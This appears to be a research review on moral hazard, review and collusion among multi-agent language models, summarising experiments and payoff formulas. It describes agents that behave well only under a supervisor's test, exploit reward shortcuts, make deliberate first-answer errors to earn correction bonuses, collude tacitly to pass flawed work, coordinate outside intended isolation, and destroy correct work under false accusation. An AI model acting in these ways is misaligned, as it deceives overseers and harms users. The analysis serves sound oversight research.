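All of this assumes that how much care a model takes depends on what it gains from taking care. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests a version of that assumption. Economists use "moral hazard" to mean that people take too little care when nobody can observe their effort and others receive much of the benefit. The paper builds on Holmström's 1982 theory of how this happens in teams.

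In the game, two agents each choose from their own list of options. They can see each option's value, but one option on each list is secretly unsafe. An agent can't check its own list for the unsafe option, only the other agent's. Checking carries a fee and means giving up the chance to earn 0.35 points on a question of its own. After checking, the agent can post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

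One experiment fixed the partner's behaviour, so that the team succeeded if the model checked and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, and Malenfant varied how much of that point went to the model. Checking benefits the model itself only if

*its share of the team's success > 0.35 + the fee*

For example, with a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, the model gains 0.40 but loses 0.45 by checking, even though checking leaves the two agents together much better off.

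Malenfant tested each model on 3,015 decisions across nine fees and found the share at which it began to check more than half the time. This share differed from the formula's value by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never checked when checking would have lost it 0.05 points, and always checked when checking would have gained it 0.05 points.

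Two other models usually checked even when checking brought them a private loss. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of such decisions, and the checking rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 always stayed above half. Opus checked in 46.3% of the loss-making decisions, but in only 14.8% of those just below the break-even point. It must have checked more often when it stood to lose more by checking, so the formula doesn't fully explain its behaviour, even though its average error is small. Fable and Opus both identified the more profitable option in every comprehension question, and in their written reasons they sometimes put the other agent's safety first.

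Malenfant also ran the whole game without a scripted partner. As the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40, Sol's rate of checking fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. A purely self-interested player would stop checking once the fee passed 0.15, because its share of the team's success would no longer cover the fee. But both agents are better off if both check, until the fee reaches 0.30, and Sol still checked 70% of the time at that fee. Fable changed in the opposite direction, checking only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. A model's willingness to check at a loss therefore depends heavily on how the task presents the choice.

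The game tests hidden effort, but no reviewer fixes the agent's mistakes. The agent gains little from checking because most of the benefit goes to someone else. Its small share reduces the return to effort much as 1 − *c* does. But the game's prompt states every payoff, while a proposer under review may not know how many of its errors the reviewer will repair.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides similar evidence about the reviewer's own care. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that contained either no error or one wrong figure, and it could check every line with nine lookups. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. It switched between the two as the error rate rose from 2% to 5%, near the break-even point set by the costs in its prompt. This resembles the all-or-nothing choice in the example and the reviewer that adjusts its audits in the inspection game.

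### Learning to succeed without checking

Malenfant then tried to improve the models' play with GEPA, a method in which a model rewrites its instructions after reading records of its own attempts and their scores. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its checking rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The prompts that Muse wrote relied on a shortcut. The game's generator always made the highest-valued option unsafe, and the prompts had Muse choose the next highest. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of value, success with these prompts fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was unsafe, it fell to zero. Without these prompts, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two conditions, so the optimisation had replaced a fairly robust method with one that worked only in the original game. Opus reached 100% with three optimised prompts. One made it check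 every time and still worked after the change, but the other two relied on the shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse's.

Malenfant proposes CREDIT, a prompt-training procedure that makes the shortcut useless. It produces several copies of each game that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can solve them all. It replays each game with and without the check, and the check earns credit only if it raises the net reward in every copy. CREDIT first trains checking, warning and using a warning separately, then all three together.

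With prompts written using CREDIT, five models kept relying on checks when the unsafe option changed position, in three optimisation runs per model. Muse and Opus completed the whole sequence almost every time, but the three open models still often failed to use the warnings they received. The procedure requires a designer to create the identical-looking copies, which is easy in an artificial game but would be much harder for something like a real software project.

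A model that stops running tests when a reviewer will fix its errors may have become careless, or it may have learned regularities in the problems that let it skip the tests reliably. Comparing its drafts on familiar problems wouldn't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also need to compare drafts on problems where those regularities no longer hold.

### Whether training takes account of corrections

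A proposer's training algorithm partly determines whether it learns to rely on corrections. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions a supervisor or safety rule may change before they are carried out.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Each task has a flaw that the agent can exploit for extra reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 points and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests it in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with an abort, which carries a 3-point penalty.

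| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs. Q-learning estimates the value of the action that actually happened. When the supervisor substitutes an abort, the algorithm learns that aborting is bad, but its estimate for exploiting stays high, so it keeps trying to exploit. Evolution strategies keep whichever overall behaviour earns the most after any effect of the supervisor, so they produced an agent that behaved well only in the test. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one that changes the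 current action.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that the agents with the lower reward are arguably preferable, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are visible. By the same reasoning, a proposer that ignores its reviewer wouldn't take less care because the reviewer fixes its errors, but it also wouldn't learn to avoid whatever the reviewer corrects.

They didn't test the algorithms that developers now commonly use for language models, such as Group-Relative Policy Optimization. If the reward in such a method depends on the repaired version, the reviewer is in effect part of the proposer's environment, and careless drafts will score well if the reviewer usually repairs them. This suggests that language models could learn the rescue effect, though that is an inference from how the update works.

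Research on robots and games offers other ways to assign credit after a correction. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), algorithms that learn only from their latest behaviour must store the agent's original action, not the corrected one. Others can store the corrected action and treat the safety filter that made the correction as an expert to imitate. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes adding a penalty whenever the agent's action needs correcting. A developer of coding models could use the imitation approach by training the proposer on the reviewer's repaired programs, which would teach it to write the repair itself.

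*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a snake game with a shield that blocked dangerous moves. The shield improved results during training, but when the agents later played without it, an agent that had never had a shield did better than all the others. This was still true when the shielded agents received a penalty of 100 for each blocked move, possibly because the shield intervened well before a collision, which made it hard for the agent to learn which danger it was avoiding.

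In theory, a large enough penalty for each correction counters the rescue effect and restores care. The snake agents had a different problem, which could arise even if taking care had no disadvantage. They had seldom experienced the consequences of a dangerous move, so they hadn't learned to avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents relied too much on a shield that was suddenly switched off. It suggests using the shield less and less often so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences.

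If the safeguard is permanent and prevents every violation, this dependence may not matter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if such a filter also restricts the agent as little as possible, an agent trained behind it without regard to safety eventually performs as well as one trained with safety in mind. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the agent's reduced burden as an advantage. In one of its games, an unshielded agent never learned to escape an opponent, while the shield let the other agent concentrate on its task. A perfect safeguard corresponds to *c* = 1 in the derivation, where final quality is perfect whatever the proposer does, but reviewers of code and reports fall far short of this.

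*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives a partial parallel for language models. It describes training models on mathematics problems with rewards that depended only on the final answer, so calls to outside tools carried no penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model's average number of tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The lack of a penalty therefore led the model to rely more on help, but a tool call can also be a way of taking care, so the result doesn't show that the model's own work got worse.

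Training can also reinforce careless drafts only if the model sometimes produces them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents had to decide whether to switch away from an action that had stopped working. When switching was rare in the starting model's training data, agents didn't learn to switch through reinforcement learning, and did so even less often afterwards. This limit is unlikely to prevent the rescue effect, because most models already produce some careless drafts, except perhaps in a proposer that checks its work every time.

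### Training one model to make two attempts

A model can also act as its own reviewer by answering a question and then trying to correct the answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to do this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In the second prompt, they tell the model that there might be an error, but not whether there is one.

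The first method tried was ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second attempt. Both attempts improved together, and the gap between them hardly changed. The model had learned to give its best answer immediately and then leave it unchanged. If the rescue effect had been at work, first attempts should have become worse or stayed the same.

This is weak evidence against the rescue effect, for three reasons. The training adjusted the model directly only on its second attempts, so the first attempts probably improved because the same weights produced both. The reward did not penalise care. The model was also poor at reviewing its own work. On a set of mathematics problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash repaired about a tenth of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones. This makes the factor 1 − *c* − *s* about 0.6, so most of any gain in first-attempt accuracy would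 still have carried through to the final answers.

Kumar and colleagues developed a method called SCoRe to train a model to correct its own errors. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempts while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the model gets a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

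| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: original model | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics: SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics: SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Mathematics: training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Programming: original model | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Programming: SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

With this bonus, a model can earn the most reward by making a mistake and then correcting it. The bonus equals the change in correctness between attempts times a multiplier, ideally above 1. With a multiplier of 2, two right answers earn 1 + 1 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. This gives the model an incentive to get the first answer wrong if the total reward influences the first attempt, as it does in the formula.

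There is no clear sign that models took less care. First attempts in mathematics were equally accurate with and without the bonus. In programming, their accuracy was 1.3 percentage points below the original model's, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The first stage of training had also deliberately kept first attempts close to the original model's.

Later work has continued to train models on their own mistakes. *S²R* (2025) first trains a model on sequences that contain up to three of its own wrong solutions, each followed by a recognition of the error, and end with a correct one. It then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the model's habit of correcting itself.

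*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) adds a challenger, which disputes the model's first answer before the model gives a final one. The model earns reward for correcting a flawed first answer, and the researchers report seeing models exploit this in their own code by making the first answer worse, but don't say how often. In the runs they present, first answers became more accurate under every version of the reward, so the exploit doesn't explain their results.

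The rescue effect only reduces the reward a proposer loses by making an error, but a bonus for repaired errors can give it a reason to write bad drafts deliberately. Suppose a right draft earns 1, a repaired error earns 1 plus a bonus *b*, and an unrepaired error earns nothing. If the reviewer repairs a share *c* of errors, a wrong draft earns *c* × (1 + *b*) on average. When the reviewer repairs 60% of errors, the proposer does better by making them whenever the bonus exceeds 0.67, even if taking care requires no effort.

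### Lazy agents in jointly trained teams

When several models are trained on one shared reward, one of them may do very little and leave the work to the others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this free-riding as a recurring failure.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in ReMA, a system in which a meta-thinking agent plans and monitors progress while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

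After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank response or repeated what the other agent had written. Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding its messages from the model and checking how much the next step changed. Both agents had contributed substantially before training, but the reasoning agent had much less influence afterwards. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6%, but the imbalance remained.

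Zhang and colleagues trace this behaviour mainly to a detail of the algorithm, although it looks like a worker leaving things to its supervisor. The update divides each exchange's learning signal by the number of turns, so if a two-turn exchange and a four-turn exchange both succeed, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Exchanges with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the algorithm reinforced them more strongly. Zhang and colleagues claim that short exchanges also have an advantage when both fail, but the same division should give a short failure the larger penalty. The bias would then favour laziness only on problems that the team already solves.

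Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't end it. The full remedy also rewards steps in proportion to their influence on later steps, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With the full remedy, accuracy rose to 78.4%. The laziness that remained after the division was removed may have been true free-riding, but the experiment doesn't establish this, and it didn't vary the meta-thinking agent's ability to make up for the reasoning agent's errors.

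Lower output per model doesn't necessarily mean laziness either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people each contribute less in larger groups. It found a much steeper decline among debating models than among people, but the models' answers were also far more alike, so an extra model often added nothing new. The paper states that it does not claim the models were loafing.

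### Telling a model that someone will review its work

The most direct test would be to tell a model that a reviewer will repair its draft, then measure the draft's quality before any repair. No such experiment appears to have been published. Studies of code review usually measure something else, such as the reviewer's effect on the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), for example, has one model write a program and another review it, then counts what the reviewer fixes and breaks. The first model's prompt asks for a complete, runnable solution and doesn't mention a reviewer, so it gives the model no reason to write differently than it would without one.

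Some experiments come close to testing whether models take less care when a reviewer will fix their errors. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) placed six agents in a chain and introduced faults that they could report. Arslan preregistered the prediction that telling the agents they shared responsibility would make them report fewer faults, and that this effect would grow with the length of the chain. Results from two models, with 345,600 requests each, didn't support the prediction. But the study measured whether agents reported faults, not how well they did their own work, and sharing responsibility is different from expecting someone to repair a mistake.

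*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model reasons less independently when it expects to work with others but exchanges no messages with them. It considers pressures such as the peers' authority and their similarity to the model, but not a promise to fix the model's errors. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed how strongly models represented a situation as a test and found that this affected safety-related behaviour differently across models. An announced reviewer might also affect models differently, perhaps making some more careful because the announcement suggests that the work matters.

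A direct test could give one model, with fixed weights, the same problems under three prompts. One wouldn't mention review, one would say that a reviewer will only score the draft, and one would say that a reviewer will repair it. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of expecting repair from the effect of being observed. To test what training does, researchers would need to train copies of the same proposer with a small penalty on effort and reviewers that repair different shares of errors, rewarding some copies for the draft and others for the repaired version. If the derivation is right, draft quality should fall as the reviewer repairs more errors, but only in the copies rewarded for the repaired version.

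## Reviewers that overrule correct proposals

Review can lower quality even if the proposer's writing doesn't change. A reviewer that can rewrite proposals will sometimes replace a correct one with a worse one, just as the judge in the court model sometimes strikes down a justified policy. Whether the reviewer's corrections make up for these errors depends largely on how good the original proposals were.

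### How good the drafts already are

Suppose a share *p* of drafts is right, and the reviewer repairs a share *c* of the wrong drafts and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Review raises quality only if (1 − *p*) × *c* is greater than *p* × *s*, which means

*p < c ÷ (c + s)*

A reviewer that repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones raises the accuracy of any proposer that is right less than 75% of the time, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right more often.

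*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* measured these rates on 116 programming problems, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both roles. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a final program.

| Proposer | Reviewer | Right drafts | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
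| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but made Opus's worse. In the last row, the reviewer repaired 30% of wrong drafts and spoiled 12% of correct ones. At those rates, review helps only if the proposer is right less than about 71% of the time. Opus was right 91% of the time. The rates also depend on the proposer. GPT-5.5 repaired a smaller share of Opus's errors than of its own, probably because the problems that Opus got wrong were harder. The harm to Opus's drafts is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

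The researchers also read some of the changes. In the harmful ones, the reviewer often discarded a working method and wrote a new program that failed, while helpful reviews tended to keep the structure and repair one flaw. The researchers didn't count how often each happened, and at least one repair only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program. The prompt always asked for a final program, so the reviewer never decided separately whether to intervene. Reviewers can also get that decision wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to fail its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

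### Correct, rule-breaking and suboptimal proposals

In many decisions, a proposal can follow every rule and still be worse than another permitted option. Ali calls such proposals suboptimal and distinguishes them from both correct and rule-breaking ones.

The experiment used two sets of 96 tasks. In the policy tasks, seven parties have preferences over seven policies, and a policy is permitted only if it is within a set distance of what one protected party wants. The correct choice is the permitted policy with the smallest total distance from everyone's preferences. In the portfolio tasks, the options are seven portfolios of public projects. The correct choice has the highest total benefit among those that stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group.

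Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each reviewed one proposal of each kind for every task, which made 288 reviews per model in each set. Ali applied both the broad rule and the evidence gate to each review message. The broad rule accepts any recommendation that the software can parse. To pass the evidence gate, the reviewer had to correctly report the figures showing that the proposal broke a rule and that the replacement didn't, and software checked those figures against the task data. Because the message was the same under both, any difference in outcome must come from the reviewer's authority.

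The gate's overall effect is a weighted sum:

*effect of the gate = π(correct) × δ(correct) + π(rule-breaking) × δ(rule-breaking) + π(suboptimal) × δ(suboptimal)*

Each π is the share of proposals of that kind. Each δ is the percentage of those proposals that end in the correct choice under the gate, minus the percentage under the broad rule. The signs of two terms follow from the rules. The gate never replaces a correct proposal, so δ(correct) can't be negative, and it never improves a suboptimal one, so δ(suboptimal) can't be positive. The experiment measured how large the terms are, in percentage points:

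| Tasks and model | δ(correct) | δ(rule-breaking) | δ(suboptimal) | Correct share above which the gate does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 2.3% |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 | 6.6% |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 | 46.2% |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 | 68.3% |

The last column assumes that no proposal breaks a rule.

With the broad power, each model made 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals worse. The gate prevented all of this damage and blocked few improvements, because one reviewer found the best policy in only 2 of the 96 suboptimal cases and the other in only 6. Both models were much better at improving portfolios, so the gate blocked many useful changes to those. If 80% of portfolio proposals were correct and the rest suboptimal, the gate would raise Mistral's result by 0.8 × 40.6 − 0.2 × 87.5 = 15 points. With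 an even split, it would lower the result by 23 points.

A principal who cares more about the rules than about the best choice has another reason to prefer the gate. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gate increased the share of final portfolios that obeyed the rules by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. For policies, the gains were 7.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

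An earlier, simpler version of the policy tasks helps explain why the reviewers spoiled so many correct proposals. In that version, only one policy respected the protected party's limit, and the models spoiled 8 and 5 of 96. They could apply the limit, so their difficulty seems to have been choosing among several permitted policies. When the models proposed suboptimal policies themselves, 68 of Qwen's 74 and 88 of Mistral's 89 were the best policy for the protected party instead of the best permitted policy for everyone. As reviewers, they may have replaced correct proposals because they favoured the protected party in the same way.

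On the models' own policy proposals, broad review had cut Qwen's correct choices from 8 to 3 and raised Mistral's from 4 to 6. The gate repaired one of Qwen's proposals, spoiled none, and changed none of Mistral's results. The gate was therefore 6.3 percentage points better than broad review for Qwen and 2.1 points worse for Mistral. Qwen had proposed 8 correct, 14 rule-breaking and 74 suboptimal policies, and Mistral had proposed 4, 3 and 89 respectively. With these shares, the formula gives differences of +5.8 points for Qwen and −2.1 for Mistral, close to the actual results, although the estimates come from the same 96 tasks. Mistral's difference is two tasks and could easily be chance.

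### Letting the reviewer leave a proposal alone

The original prompt always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the reviewers to change something. In a follow-up on 48 of the policy tasks, Ali told the reviewers to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate if they couldn't verify the comparison.

| Outcome, out of 48 proposals of each kind | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposal left alone | 48 | 0 |
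| Rule-breaking proposal replaced by a permitted one | 27 | 47 |
| Suboptimal proposal replaced by the best one | 0 | 30 |
| Suboptimal proposal replaced by a rule-breaking one | 0 | 5 |

Qwen stopped spoiling correct proposals but also stopped improving suboptimal ones, and it kept 19 proposals that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, slightly worse than before, when it had kept 5 of them. Neither model escalated. Adding the gate made no difference to Qwen's results. For Mistral, the gate protected all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements.

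Asking reviewers for more detailed evidence didn't reliably help either. When Ali required them to state the total distance for their recommended policy, Qwen reached the best policy in 17 of 288 cases, down from 23. Mistral improved from 24 to 34 but broke the protected party's limit more often.

Ali worked alone, using two small, compressed models and synthetic tasks that listed seven options and had a known answer. The same model acted as both proposer and reviewer. Reviewers may spoil correct proposals much less often elsewhere, as they did in the programming experiment. The formula doesn't depend on these details, but developers would have to measure each of its terms for their own system. The gate also requires a rule that software can check, and a badly written rule will protect the wrong proposals.

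### Other kinds of proof

Other researchers have tried different ways to make a reviewer support its findings with evidence. In *CIVER* (2026), Song and Zhao test a code reviewer's findings by trying targeted repairs, and report that this correctly identifies 77% of genuine defects. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) places a mechanical check on numbers after every agent in a chain. Only 1 of the check's 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But in 87 of them, the next agent failed to carry the correction forward and left a gap, so an accurate check doesn't guarantee a repair.

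If software can score the output, the system can keep the old version until a new one scores higher. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes an automated search for the best way to predict outcomes in a dataset. A small Llama model kept praising the strongest method while suggesting steadily worse ones, and the score of its suggestions fell from 0.930 to 0.651. The search lost nothing because it had kept its best result. Unlike Ali's gate, this rule would also accept an improvement to a suboptimal proposal, but it depends on how well the score measures quality.

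### Proposers that give in to an objection

Even if a reviewer can't rewrite answers, the proposer may abandon a correct one after accepting a mistaken objection. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 competition mathematics problems once each, then gave the same answers to three reviewers. If a reviewer rejected an answer, the proposer read the criticism and could revise.

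| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model reviewing its own work caught the most errors, but it also rejected 18 right answers, a third of those it had proposed. The proposer kept 15 of them despite the criticism and changed the other three, all to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, only 43 answers would have been right at the end, fewer than with no review. The better result for gpt-oss-20b may partly reflect a technical problem, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. The gain from self-review could also be due to chance.

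Ignoring criticism protects a proposer's correct answers from a poor reviewer, but it also leaves a good reviewer's corrections unused. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared two arrangements of the same model on 4,181 competition problems. In one, a separate reviewer sent criticism to the proposer. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The separate reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. But its valid criticism changed the answer in only 33.6% of cases, compared with 93.5% in the discussion, and led to a repair in 5.1%, compared with 28.6%. The discussion solved 89.2% of the problems and the reviewer arrangement 85.2%.

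Requiring the proposer to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the text the proposer was working from improved accuracy somewhat. The two arrangements differ in several other ways, so how far the proposer took up the criticism may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

Agents built on recent models also give in to false accusations about finished work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on tasks where the work was already correct and the agent had evidence supporting it. The agent then received a false claim, from a user, a teammate or a file, that the work had caused a later fault. It couldn't access the facts needed to settle the claim, so the best response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6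 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

Some agents damaged correct work even after finding the evidence in its favour. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed but removed the certificate anyway, which cut off encrypted access to the site.

Mao and colleagues then told agents not to reverse verified work without new evidence they could check. Across two models, this reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in without evidence reduced it to 10.8%. Every accusation in the experiment was false, so these figures don't count justified corrections that such rules might prevent. Losing justified corrections was the main loss under Ali's gate. None of the accusers was a reviewer model, and agents may respond differently to one.

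### Conformity in debates

In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 2026) ran one round among five copies of GPT-4o, using 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed. They also asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, and 37% of answers still changed. Counting every change after a debate as conformity would therefore exaggerate the other models' influence.

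| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only on seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on also seeing their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The last two rows count only changes to an answer that another copy of the model had given. Changes from right to wrong are hard to compare with changes from wrong to right, because a model can't adopt a right answer that no peer has given. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right answers with wrong ones for which at least one peer had given the right answer, adjusting for how many peers supported the original answer. After seeing their peers' answers, models abandoned 24% of the right answers and corrected 33% of the wrong ones.

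These gains didn't improve the group's decision. Across all 4,900 sampled questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time after a full debate, exactly as often as when each copy had reconsidered alone, and the debate used 57% more tokens. Models also seem to have been swayed more by how many peers gave an answer than by their arguments. In a test with constructed answers from four peers, accuracy was 14% when one peer was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

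Smaller models often do worse after debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After debate, accuracy on common-sense questions fell by 0.8 to 8.0 points in all ten groups, but six improved on school mathematics. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna report that other agents' reasoning disrupted up to 70% of previously correct reasoning in groups of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate was no more accurate than letting each agent revise alone.

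Even when models frequently abandon correct answers, overall accuracy may fall only slightly. According to *SLMJury* (2026), when three copies of a small judging model disagreed at first, the one that was right gave way in 35–40% of cases. Accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because unanimous right answers ended the debate before any copy could change them. The problem was even rarer in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), where fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer. The more common failure was replacing one wrong answer with another.

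These effects are harder to measure when no test can settle which answers are right. In *RAudit* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same responses to 1,000 questions about cause and effect, and whether criticism appeared to help depended on which model was the judge.

### Self-correction since 2023

Language models can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when they review their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that asking a model to review its own reasoning without outside feedback usually didn't help and often made its answers worse. Some later results are similar. Across five models in *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the worsened answers, the model had flagged a nonexistent problem in a correct solution.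 The losses were largest on easy questions, where more of the first answers were right.

More recently, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that self-correction improved the pooled results on every benchmark. It worked best on logic puzzles in which a model has to find values that make a formula true, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% of all its answers and changed none from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its answers to those questions had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its right answers.

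A net gain in accuracy can also hide how often right answers are spoiled. When *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted models to reconsider their answers to mathematics problems, 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. These figures imply that the models corrected about 23% of their wrong answers and spoiled a similar share of their right ones. Accuracy rose because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, reconsidering would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 50%.

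Training can change those rates. After Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini to correct itself, its second attempts at mathematics problems were more accurate than its first. Before the training, they had been less accurate.

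## Collusion and shared bias between proposer and reviewer

A reviewer can also fail by passing work it should have stopped. If proposer and reviewer both gain from this, they are colluding, even without an agreement. People also use the word for problems in which neither model gains anything, so it helps to separate four cases:

- explicit coordination: the models exchange messages and settle what each will do;
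- tacit collusion: the models agree on nothing, but their rewards favour flawed work from one and silence from the other;
- favouritism: the reviewer scores a related model's work higher than equally good work from other models;
- a shared blind spot: the reviewer misses an error because it would have made the same one.

Models sometimes coordinate without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began exchanging messages and adopted conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid getting in each other's way. These agents weren't paired as proposers and reviewers, so the episode isn't evidence that reviewers collude.

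### When silence pays both models

Tacit collusion requires only a badly designed reward. Suppose a developer wants a smooth process and gives both models 1 point whenever a proposal goes through without an objection, and nothing when the reviewer objects. Writing a sound proposal takes 0.2 points off the proposer's reward, and checking takes 0.1 points off the reviewer's. A reviewer that checks always finds a flaw if there is one. Each cell gives the proposer's reward, then the reviewer's:

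| | Reviewer passes it unchecked | Reviewer checks it and objects to any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposal | 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Flawed proposal | 1, 1 | 0, −0.1 |

The reviewer earns more by passing the proposal unchecked, whether the proposal is sound or flawed. The proposer then earns 1 for flawed work and 0.8 for sound work. The only equilibrium is therefore for the proposer to submit flawed work and the reviewer to raise no objection. The principal gets flawed work every time and sees no disputes to suggest a problem.

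Even a reviewer rewarded for giving the right verdict may learn to accept unsupported work without objecting. In the game that *PROVE* (2026) analyses, accepting work that lacks evidence earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that accepting turns out to be the rewarded verdict. If *p* is 0.9, accepting earns 9 points and rejecting earns 1. Without any training, the agents came to accept unsupported work more often by reflecting on the feedback in their prompts.

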